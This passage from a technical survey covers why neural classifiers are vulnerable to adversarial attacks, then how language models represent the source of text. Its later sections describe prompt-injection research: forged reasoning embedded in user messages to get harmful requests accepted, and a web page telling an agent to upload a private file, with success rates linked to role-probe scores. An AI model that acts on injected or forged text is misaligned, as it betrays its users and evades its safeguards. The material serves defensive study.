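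A correlation of 0.16 means that the overlap accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how an attack affects the other classes. There may also be little for the overlap to predict. If ten class directions are spread as evenly as possible around a centre, every pair has an inner product of −1/9, or about −0.11, and the formula predicts no push on any third class. The mean overlap at width 10 is 0.12, close to the magnitude this arrangement would give, and the attacks still succeed.

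Ordinary ten-class networks resemble the last row more than the first, since their final hidden state usually has far more than ten dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues also trained the transformer without a bottleneck, leaving it with 384 dimensions. With the weight decay they used elsewhere (a penalty that keeps weights small during training), the correlation was 0.14. Making the penalty twenty times stronger reduced the number of dimensions that carried 95% of the variation from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose to 0.79. Class overlap can therefore shape attacks without a deliberate bottleneck, but the effect was strong only with much heavier weight decay.

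Overlap may matter more when there are many classes. ResNet18, for example, sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions. Features in earlier layers may also overlap even if the classes do not. The experiment measured only the class directions, so it does not show whether overlap in earlier layers explains the remaining vulnerability.

### Adversarial training and overlap

If superposition causes vulnerability, making a network more robust might reduce its superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with toy networks that had to reproduce 100 features from 20 hidden units. They first varied how often the features were present, and found that networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. Networks that stored features in opposite pairs were an exception, probably because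 each feature overlaps with only one other, so an attacker cannot add up many small contributions.

They then trained new networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. These robust networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In the pair of networks they compared for overlap, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The robust networks were often less vulnerable than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

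In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) repeated the experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, including two at which ordinary training kept all 100. This connects superposition to a rival theory, that the vulnerability comes from fragile but useful patterns in the data. It also complicates the causal argument, because the attacks were several times larger than the full strength of a weak feature. Training would therefore have favored dropping the weak features even if they had not overlapped with any others, and the reduction in overlap could be a side effect of dropping them.

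The evidence from full-sized networks is indirect, because nobody knows their true features. Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a hidden state from a few directions chosen from a long list. The autoencoders rebuilt the hidden states of the more robust versions more accurately with the same number of directions. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. But robust training could make hidden states simpler in other ways, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the experiment did not test such alternatives.

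Attacks also activated more of the autoencoders' features. In the last stage of ResNet18, the average number of active features rose from 126 on ordinary images to 351 under an attack that took many small steps, but only to 128 under a single-step attack. We would expect the increase if attacks work by combining many small overlaps, but an autoencoder might also use more features simply because an attacked hidden state is unusual. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly in a real network, and so could not measure how much it contributes.

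In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that a network can become more robust without storing fewer features, which is evidence against a simple link between feature overlap and vulnerability to attack. They estimated the number of features in a network from how evenly an autoencoder's activity was spread across its directions. Adversarial training sometimes increased this number while making the network more robust, mainly on simple tasks where the network had spare capacity. On harder tasks, or in smaller networks, the number fell. Both patterns appeared across several kinds of image network, including ResNet18. The measure counts features but doesn't show how their directions are arranged, so more features need not mean more harmful overlap.

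### Overlap as a form of ill-conditioning

The example with 100 features in 20 dimensions shows how overlap relates to ill-conditioning. Suppose the directions are spread so evenly that all 20 nonzero singular values of the forward map equal √(100/20) ≈ 2.24. Two features at strength 1 are 1.41 apart in the input. If their directions have an inner product of 0.2, their hidden states are about 1.26 apart. If the attacker added noise to the hidden state, this pair would be well-conditioned, with a noise amplification of only 1.12.

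But here the attacker changes the input, and the forward map can enlarge that change by a factor of 2.24. Moving the hidden state halfway from one feature to the other, a distance of 0.63, requires an input change of 0.63/2.24 ≈ 0.28, compared with 0.71 if the features did not overlap. At the halfway point, no decoder that sees only the hidden state can tell which feature was originally present.

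Overlap therefore reduces the change the attacker needs by a factor of 2.5. This factor is the most the map can stretch any change, 2.24, divided by how much it stretches the difference between the two features, 1.26/1.41 ≈ 0.89. It is like a condition number that counts only the differences that matter. As with the nearly parallel channels, the problem lies in the forward map, so more dimensions would help but a better decoder would not.

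A map's rank does not determine which directions are weak. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions. In both versions, the first two classes have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The third has direction (1, 1)/√2 in version A and (1, −1)/√2 in version B. Both maps have rank 2 and singular values of √2 and 1, so their condition numbers are also equal. But the direction that A stretches least, (1, −1)/√2, is the one that B stretches most.

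This difference affects an attack from class 1 to class 2. In A, the third direction is perpendicular to w₂ − w₁, so the best attack leaves the third class's inputs unchanged. In B, the best attack changes those inputs more than any others. If the network scores classes along these same directions, an attack of length ε moves the gap between the two scores by √2·ε in A and by 2ε in B. An examiner therefore needs to know how the directions are arranged, as well as the number of features and dimensions.

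### Low-rank weights and condition numbers

Other research measures the conditioning of a network's weights directly. In *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) define a network's condition number as the largest factor by which it can magnify a small relative change in its input. They prove that, for a simple layered network, this number is at most the product of the condition numbers of its weight matrices and activation functions.

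A common way to shrink a network is to give its weight matrices a low rank, which can make them badly conditioned. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake, 2025) gives the example of a layer in VGG16, an image classifier, whose condition number was 1.97 in the full network and 3.38 in the low-rank version. Under the same attack, the full network was 54.96% accurate and the low-rank one 43.39%. Condition numbers this small can still matter because the bound on a network's sensitivity multiplies them across layers. Ten layers at 1.97 give about 880, while ten at 3.38 give about 195,000. The real sensitivity is usually far lower than the bound, since the most sensitive directions of successive layers rarely align.

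Savostianova and colleagues also tried limiting the condition numbers during training. The table shows results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack they tested.

| Network | Parameters removed | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Low rank, no limit | 50% | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| Low rank, condition number at most 1.1 | 50% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
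| Low rank, condition number exactly 1 | 50% | 91.3% | 41.6% |

Limiting the condition number helped, but a limit of 1.1 worked better than perfect conditioning, so the condition number alone does not determine robustness. As defined here, it ignores the null space, so it can also miss superposition entirely. For example, the evenly spread map from 100 features to 20 dimensions has a perfect condition number of 1, although overlap makes it easier to attack.

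In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) trained networks to concentrate their weights in a few large singular values while keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. As the concentration increased, attacks aligned more closely with the directions of those singular values, and accuracy under attack fell. Concentration also made it easier to find a single change that fooled the network on many images. Making all the weights larger increased vulnerability to ordinary attacks but did not make such a change easier to find.

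These results show that a classifier can greatly amplify small changes, but not that its images are hard to tell apart. A classifier is a decoder, so a large singular value in its weights may be a flaw in the decoder. Limiting the condition numbers in VGG16 improved accuracy under attack without changing the images, which suggests that the original weights were at least part of the problem.

Stevinson and colleagues likewise conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. An attack uses whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input. They expect superposition to matter most when a network has little capacity for its task.

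## Ruling out other causes of fragile classification

When Stevinson and colleagues widened the bottleneck in their vision transformers, most of the overlap between classes disappeared, but accuracy under attack hardly improved. Something else kept those networks fragile. A classifier can fail on images that are easy to tell apart if training doesn't produce a rule that separates them robustly.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Ill-conditioned images would be an example of the first, since no decoder could then separate the classes under attack. Bubeck and colleagues count human vision as evidence against the first reason,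 because people recognise altered images with few errors. That evidence covers everyday photographs but not, for example, scans with missing measurements.

### Predictive but brittle patterns

Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many adversarial examples exploit such patterns.

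A feature here is a function f that assigns a number to each image x, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker changes each image, within the allowed limits, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

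Suppose each image gives two independent measurements. The first, x₁, averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second, x₂, averages 0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The most accurate rule uses the sign of

4x₁ + 500x₂

and makes fewer than one error in ten million. But an attacker who can change each measurement by 0.1 moves the average score for the first class from 29 to −21.4, so the rule is almost always wrong. A rule that uses only x₁ is right 97.7% of the time without an attack and 96.4% of the time under this one. The class averages are about 2 apart, twenty times the attacker's limit, so the inputs are not to blame. The accurate rule fails because it relies on the wrong measurement.

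Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such patterns:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary network labels the image a cat.
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

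The table shows the new networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule might label every dog as a cat, so a network that learned from the visible animals would do badly on the test. The new networks must have learned from the tiny changes to the images, which therefore contain patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs.

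Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. To identify attacks that work differently, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measured how much each attack changed the copies' average output. An attack that hardly affects the copies probably exploits a quirk of the attacked network. By their loosest criterion, such quirks accounted for 64% of successful attacks that changed each pixel by at most 1 of 255 brightness levels, but only 0.2% when the limit was 8 levels. When they designed attacks to leave the copies unaffected and trained new networks on the attacked images, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. This method assumes that the copies learn the same patterns from the data. Ilyas and colleagues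 had already allowed for other causes of vulnerability.

The experiment doesn't rule out feature overlap. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, the best attack also raised the target class's own inputs, so a new network could have learned something true from it. Stronger evidence comes from changing the training images. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt them to keep mainly the features that a robust network uses, and ordinary training then produced a more robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 42.2% for attacks of 3 brightness levels. For attacks of 8 levels it was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The rebuilt images still contained non-robust features. Even this test doesn't rule out overlap, because removing features also leaves fewer to overlap.

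*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports such features in medical data. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered photographs on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and presents evidence that non-robust features can mislead a network even when there is no attacker. It also cites a 2023 argument that these features are shortcuts that help only in supervised training, where each example has a label. A language model that judges a passage's source by its style may be using a similar shortcut.

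### Too few training examples

A classifier may need more examples to become robust than to become accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple kind of data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each example is a vector of d numbers equal to yθ plus independent Gaussian noise, where y is the class (1 or −1) and θ is a fixed vector of Euclidean length √d. The standard deviation of the noise is at most a constant times d^(1/4).

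Suppose d = 10,000, the standard deviation is 5, and every entry of θ is 1 or −1. The learner multiplies one training example by its class and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. For a new example from class 1, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so its sign is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, and their average absolute value is about 4.07 instead of 1. An attacker who changes every number in the new example by 0.25 can therefore lower the score by about 0.25 × 10,000 × 4.07 ≈ 10,200, which makes the classifier wrong about half the time.

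Averaging 100 examples reduces the average size of the weights to about 1. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 2,500, which almost never changes its sign. The class averages are 200 apart and the attack has length 25, so the classes were already robustly separable, and the earlier classifier was fragile because its estimate of θ was too inaccurate.

For attacks of size ε up to 0.25 per number, Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for robust accuracy, and that at the highest noise level every algorithm needs at least about ε²√d/log d. Ordinary accuracy needs only one example. This gap depends on the data. In their second model, every number is 1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number to 1 or −1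 needs only one, because rounding removes the attacker's small changes.

A large gap between training and test accuracy under attack is a sign of a data shortage. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified almost all its training images under attack but only 47% of new ones. If the classes were too close together to withstand the changes the attacker is allowed to make, we would expect many errors on the training images as well.

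Two results from 2026 seem to contradict the claim that robustness needs more data. Both use the VC dimension of a set of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proves that if some member of the set makes no errors under attack, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently prove the same bound and a matching one for sets with no perfect member. Ordinary learning needs just as many examples when the learner must cope with every possible distribution, so robustness does not require more data in that setting.

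This is compatible with the gap in the Gaussian model. Linear classifiers on inputs of 10,000 numbers have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so the new bounds allow for learning that needs thousands of examples. Schmidt and colleagues compare one example for ordinary learning with roughly √10,000 = 100 for robust learning, on data where ordinary learning is unusually easy.

The 2026 papers also explain why data alone may not be enough. For some sets of classifiers with a VC dimension of just 1, a learner that must choose a single member of the set can fail however many examples it sees. The new methods avoid this by training many robust classifiers on random samples of the data and taking a majority vote. An attacker may fool each classifier with a different change, but few changes fool most of them at once. Montasser proves that the number of training runs must sometimes grow exponentially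 with the VC dimension, even with unlimited data.

Experiments also suggest that more data alone has limited value. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models and found that ten times more data reduced attack success by 3.2% on average, while a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. Those tests used random noise, masks and changes of style, so they give only indirect evidence about worst-case attacks. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) measured accuracy that is mathematically guaranteed to hold under small changes, and found that the gains from extra data eventually shrink unless the network grows too.

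### Computational hardness

The data may determine a robust classifier that no fast algorithm can find. Bubeck and colleagues show that a learner with unlimited time needs little data. The learner tests every candidate classifier against all allowed changes to the training images and keeps the best one. The number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing among 2^10,000 candidates takes on the order of 10,000 examples, but testing them all would take an impossible amount of time.

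In one constructed task, the gap between the data and the computing time needed to learn a robust classifier appears unavoidable. The data look like Gaussian noise in most directions. In a hidden, randomly chosen subspace, the two classes form well-separated groups, but their means, variances and many higher moments match those of a Gaussian. A classifier that uses this subspace can withstand large changes to the input. A linear classifier is easy to learn and also accurate, but it is not robust.

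The hardness proof covers statistical query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data. Gradient descent and most other common methods work this way. Bubeck and colleagues prove that such an algorithm needs exponentially many averages to find a robust classifier, even if each average is exponentially precise. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) later proved hardness for a similar task in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, using a standard cryptographic assumption instead of restricting the algorithm.

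Neither paper shows that recognising photographs is such a task, and robust classifiers are not always hard to compute. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) gives an algorithm for Gaussian data that finds a robust classifier. Its error is at most ε higher than that of the best classifier with few points near its boundary, meaning that a point lies within distance r of the boundary with probability at most Kr, for every r. When Kr is no larger than about ε, the algorithm's running time is roughly d^(K²/ε²), which nearly matches a lower bound for learning without any robustness requirement.

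Finding the worst change to an input is itself a hard problem. Lange and colleagues avoid it by adding a variable a to the polynomial that the algorithm learns, making it Q(x, a). They require Q to rise at least as fast in a as it does in any direction of x. Moving x by a distance r then cannot raise Q by more than increasing a by r would, so Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r) limit the effect of any attack of size r. The algorithm enforces this condition approximately and then smooths the polynomial.

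Their result answers the hardness argument for Gaussian data, but the data in Bubeck and colleagues' task only resemble a Gaussian. The algorithm is also far from practical, since with K = 1 and ε = 0.1 the exponent is about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Failed attempts to train a robust classifier cannot confirm computational hardness, because they would also occur if a fast algorithm existed but nobody had found it. A fast method that succeeded with the same data and network would rule out computational hardness.

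### Networks of fixed size

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, prove that fixing a network's size before training can make it fragile. They consider ReLU networks, a common type built from straight-line pieces, that label points in a cube as 0 or 1. For many labelling rules and data distributions, the following holds with high probability once there are enough data points:

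- Some network of the fixed size labels every training and validation point correctly.
- Every network of that size has at least q of these points near which it is wrong, and the same tiny change to at most two coordinates reaches the error from each of them.
- A network of a different size is correct on all the points and in a small region around each.

The second statement covers every network of the chosen size, so no training method, including adversarial training, can avoid it. More data does not help and can make the problem worse, because the network size needed for stability grows with the amount of data. According to Bastounis and colleagues, the accurate networks fail because they learn a feature that predicts the label but is unstable, the same fault Ilyas and colleagues describe.

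The theorem explains less about real classifiers than its conclusion suggests. The number of data points it requires is at least a constant times

q^(3/2) × [(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…]^(3/2)

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of neurons in the hidden layers. With one hidden layer of 99 neurons and q = 100, that is about a million points if the constant is 1. The theorem then guarantees 100 fragile points in a million, whereas Szegedy and colleagues found an attack for every image they tried. The guarantee for the stable network is also narrow. It covers a distance that shrinks as 1/n⁴ with the number of points n, so for 1,000 points it is at most about 10⁻¹², again ignoring constants. One brightness level in an image is about 0.004.

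Later research partly supports the idea that robustness needs larger networks. Zimmerli found that model size mattered more than data. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that their majority vote may work by adding capacity, though they have no formal proof. Neither result tests the theorem.

A wider network should be more robust whether the fragility comes from fixed size or from feature overlap, so widening alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. The width needed for robustness should rise with the number of data points if fixed size is the cause, but depend on the number of features if overlap is the cause.

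A second theorem by Bastounis and colleagues shows that, for some standard training problems, a nearly optimal network exists but no algorithm can find it with a probability above one half. Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023), in *Computability of Optimizers*, prove related limits for a wide range of optimisation problems. Their proof uses problems that can be arbitrarily close together while their solutions stay a fixed distance apart. This violates Hadamard's third condition, but the instability is in the step from the training problem to the network, not in the step from an image to its label.

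### Tilted decision boundaries

Natural images fill only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary can separate two classes within this region but tilt so far toward the region that it passes close to every image. Tanay and Griffin (2016) propose in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that this tilt causes adversarial examples.

In the linear case, the tilt is the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the two class averages. Suppose the data have variance 1 along that line and 0.000001 in some perpendicular direction. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees towards the perpendicular direction changes only 0.2% of the predicted labels, so accuracy hardly changes. But the distance from each class average to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the angle, which falls from 0.99 to 0.16, so the attacker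 needs a change only about one sixth as large.

Some tilting improves accuracy because the low-variance direction contains real evidence about the class. The classifier is then using a non-robust feature, as with the rule 4x₁ + 500x₂. Other tilting only fits chance patterns in the training data. Tanay and Griffin found that a linear classifier with too little regularisation tilted in this way, while proper regularisation prevented the strongest adversarial examples. To distinguish the two kinds, an examiner can increase the regularisation and measure accuracy on new images. If robustness improves and accuracy does not fall, the tilt was not helping accuracy.

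Ill-conditioning can cause this kind of tilt, but it does so during training. When least squares learns the weights, a direction in which the training images hardly vary has a small singular value, and the solution amplifies label errors by dividing them by that value. Tikhonov regularisation limits this amplification. Regularisation made the two nearly parallel channels look alike, but it does little harm here if the direction contains no evidence about the class.

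The tilting account is proven for linear classifiers and has some support, but no proof, for deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives indirect support. In a network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack, the set of inputs that the network assigns to one class had far more dimensions than the natural images of that class. Such a set extends well beyond the data, as the tilting account requires.

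Crawford and colleagues' results fit less well. They tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm. At 1 brightness level, it cut the share of attacks that exploited quirks of one network from 64% to 28%, but it did not increase the change needed to manipulate patterns in the data. Like useless tilting, these quirks don't help to predict the class. However, Crawford and colleagues link them to sharp curvature, whereas a tilted boundary can be completely flat.

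### What each cause predicts

Several causes can act at once, so an examiner should change one thing at a time. Adding a measurement is a useful test because it directly fixes ill-conditioned inputs but may do little for a classifier that relies on brittle patterns. For example, if a third measurement as good as x₁ were added to the rule 4x₁ + 500x₂, the most accurate rule would give it a weight of only 4, and the attack would still lower the average score to −17.8.

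The predictions in the table are inferences from the arguments for each cause. "More computation" means a longer search for a robust classifier, including adversarial training. "Wider representation" means more dimensions in the hidden layers, and "extra measurement" means a new input that separates the classes by more than the attacker's limit.

| Cause | More data | More computation | Wider representation | Extra measurement |
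|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-conditioned inputs | No help | No help | No help | Large gain |
| Overlapping features | Little help | Some help, if training drops features | Large gain | Little help unless the network also widens |
| Brittle patterns | Little help | Helps, at a cost in accuracy | Little help | Little help with ordinary training |
| Too few examples | Large gain | No help | No help | Helps if fewer examples are then enough |
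| Computational hardness | No help | Helps, but may take exponential time | No help | Helps if a robust rule becomes easy to find |
| Fixed network size | No help, or worse | No help | Helps if size keeps pace with the data | No clear prediction |
| Useless boundary tilt | Helps by reducing overfitting | Helps, at little cost in accuracy | Little help | Little help without regularisation |

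## Measuring how a language model represents the source of text

According to the injectivity theorem, a correct role tag always leaves some difference between the hidden states of user text and tool text. Whether the two are robustly separable depends on how large that difference is and whether an attacker's choice of words can cancel it. Here, the forward map is the part of the network that turns tokens into hidden states at a given layer, and the decoder is the later layers, which produce the reply. Researchers have measured distances between hidden states and trained small classifiers to predict the role from them.

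### Margins and lower Lipschitz constants

In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, Mikael von Strauss measured how far apart language models' last-token states are for different prompts. The separation margin m of a set of prompts is the smallest distance between any two of these states. If errors move every state by less than m/2, no two states can coincide. Larger errors can make the two closest states coincide, as with the readings of the two microphones.

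The margin gives a limit on how coarsely a computer can store the states. Quantisation rounds each coordinate to one of a fixed number of levels, 256 with 8 bits and 16 with 4 bits. If the levels are δ apart, rounding moves each coordinate by at most δ/2, and a state with d coordinates by at most √d·δ/2. No two prompts can collide if this is less than m/2, which means

δ < m/√d

In Llama 3.1 8B, d is 4,096, so the levels must be less than m/64 apart. If the levels cover the range from −R to R, where R is the size of the largest coordinate in a layer, 8-bit rounding is safe as long as R is less than about 2m, and 4-bit rounding as long as R is less than about 0.12m.

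Von Strauss tested Llama 3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 film reviews and web texts. No two prompts collided at full precision or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers, where R was too large for the guarantee to hold. Von Strauss rounded only saved copies of the hidden states, so the test did not measure how a model behaves when it runs at 4 bits.

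Hidden states grow longer in deeper layers, so to compare layers fairly, the margin is divided by the average length of the states in each layer. Because the closest pair of prompts may be an outlier, Von Strauss measured each prompt's distance to its nearest neighbour and reported the value that 1% of prompts fall below. This normalised margin stayed roughly constant across layers and for prompts of 16 to 512 tokens. In a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch, it stayed near 0.2 throughout training, which means that even prompts with unusually close neighbours were about a fifth of a typical state's length away from them.

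The lower Lipschitz constant measures how little a state can move when the text changes. It is the smallest ratio, across all pairs of prompts, of the distance between their states to the number of positions at which their tokens differ. Von Strauss estimated it from 50,000 random pairs, again using the lowest 1%. The constant fell as the prompts got longer, especially in the larger models, which suggests that long contexts compress the differences between prompts.

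Much of this fall may come from how the constant is defined. Two unrelated texts differ at nearly every position, so a pair of 512-token prompts has about 32 times as many differences as a pair of 16-token prompts. If the longer prompts' states were only as far apart as the shorter prompts' states, the constant would fall to about 1/32 of its value. The stable margins suggest something like this happened. Each differing token accounted for less of the distance in longer prompts, but the closest prompts did not clearly become harder to tell apart.

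### Why distance between prompts is not distance between roles

These measurements compare different texts. A film review and a news story have different subjects, so their hidden states could be far apart even if the network stored nothing about who wrote them. The texts were also plain passages, not conversations divided by role tags.

For prompt injection, the relevant comparison is between the same passage under a user tag and under a tool tag. These two inputs differ by only a few tokens, which may come hundreds of tokens before the sentence that contains the attack, so their states could be much closer than those of two film reviews. Adding such pairs to a set of prompts can shrink its margin but cannot increase it, so a large margin for unrelated texts does not guarantee a large margin for roles.

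Half the margin is the largest error in the hidden state that is harmless in every direction, but an attacker who writes a web page can change the state only by choosing words. Those words might move the state a long way without affecting the part that records the tag, or a short way in the direction that separates user text from tool text. An examiner therefore needs to know which directions encode the role and how far wording can move the state along them.

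### Training a probe on identical text

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each coordinate of a hidden state by a weight and adds the results. Training one to recognise roles from ordinary conversations would not isolate the effect of the role tags. User messages have user tags, but they also tend to contain questions, so the probe could learn to recognise questions instead.

Ye and colleagues avoided this by placing identical text under different tags. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from web crawls and put each under up to five tags: system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool. They added filler where needed to keep the passages at matching positions, and trained the probe on the hidden states of the passages, excluding the tag tokens. Since the copies had the same words, the probe could tell them apart only by the effect of the tag.

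The probe gives each token a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it correctly identified the tags on new neutral passages and the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. In one conversation about growing tomatoes, gpt-oss-20b's own reasoning received an average reasoning score of 85%. The score was still 83% when the researchers removed every tag. When they put the entire conversation under a user tag, the model's reasoning received a reasoning score of 85% and a user score of 2%.

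They then scored user messages from 200 real conversations twice, once under the correct user tag and once with a tool tag covering the whole conversation. The table gives the average scores from a middle layer.

| Model | User score, user tag | Tool score, user tag | User score, tool tag | Tool score, tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
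| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

User-style text marked as tool output still scored 76% to 88% as user text. If the tag determined the score, the third column would be near 0% and the last near 100%. Ye and colleagues call this result role confusion, meaning the network represents text as the role it resembles instead of the role its tag gives it.

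Changing the tag lowered the ratio of the user score to the tool score from about 23 to about 8 in gpt-oss-120b and from about 20 to about 4 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. These ratios are rough because they come from averages, but the shift was consistent in both models. It was too small to outweigh the style of the text, and Ye and colleagues describe the tags as "weak offsets" to style.

### Confusion and attack success

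A probe score could be accurate without being related to the model's behaviour, so Ye and colleagues tested whether it predicts successful attacks. In one attack, a user message contains a harmful request and forged reasoning, which is text that imitates the model's private reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. Across six OpenAI models and 313 harmful requests, about 61% of these attacks succeeded on average. When another model reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but no longer imitate the model's reasoning, the success rate fell to 10%.

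The fall is probably too large to be explained by the rewording making the arguments less convincing, since forgeries with absurd justifications worked about as well as those with plausible ones, at 60% and 63%. In gpt-oss-20b, the forged text had an average reasoning score of 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning. Rewording lowered the forgeries' average to 29%. When the researchers sorted all 626 original and reworded attempts by score, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest.

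The second test used the attack in which a web page tells an agent to upload a private file. Ye and colleagues placed the same instruction, word for word, in 212 frames, some of which falsely stated who was speaking. They measured the user score of the instruction alone, before the model produced anything. Over 1,000 trials with gpt-oss-20b, the agent uploaded the file in 2% of trials in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest-scoring group.

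The user score still predicted whether an attack succeeded after a statistical adjustment for the role that each frame claimed. The adjustment was needed because frames that claim to come from the user might raise the score but succeed for some other reason. In the fitted model, a rise of 10 percentage points in the user score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. This is strong evidence that the score tracks something relevant to the attack, but weaker evidence that what it measures causes the success, because changing the frame also changes other parts of the hidden state.

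In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) found a similar pattern in two more models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They trained role probes on both and used them to score how much injected text resembled system text. For each model, they compared the scores of 2,000 attacks with those of 1,000 harmless inputs. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

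| Measurement | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained to detect injected text | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Attention to the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The role probe separated successful attacks from harmless inputs better than it separated failed ones, while the probe trained to detect injections was better at separating the failed attacks. A blatant injection may be easy for the network both to recognise and to refuse, so the network can recognise an attack without being controlled by it. The best indicator of a successful attack was how far attention had shifted from the user's task at the end of the prompt. Role confusion is therefore one measurable sign of a successful injection, but not always the most informative one. Gupta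 and Tembey adapted all the methods to a single prompt format and added attacks chosen because they had succeeded, so these results do not rank the original methods.

### How a probe can miss a role that is there

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist in the network's internal representation. Their results show that style can overwhelm a probe trained on neutral text, but a better decoder might still recover the tag from the same hidden states.

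Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates:

h₁ = 3s + t
h₂ = 0.5t

Here t is 1 under a user tag and −1 under a tool tag, and s measures style, from −1 for text that resembles tool output to 1 for text that resembles a user's message. Neutral text has s = 0, so its states are (1, 0.5) under the user tag and (−1, −0.5) under the tool tag. The linear probe that leaves the widest gap between these two points computes

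2h₁ + h₂

and labels the text as user text if the result is positive. It is always right about neutral text.

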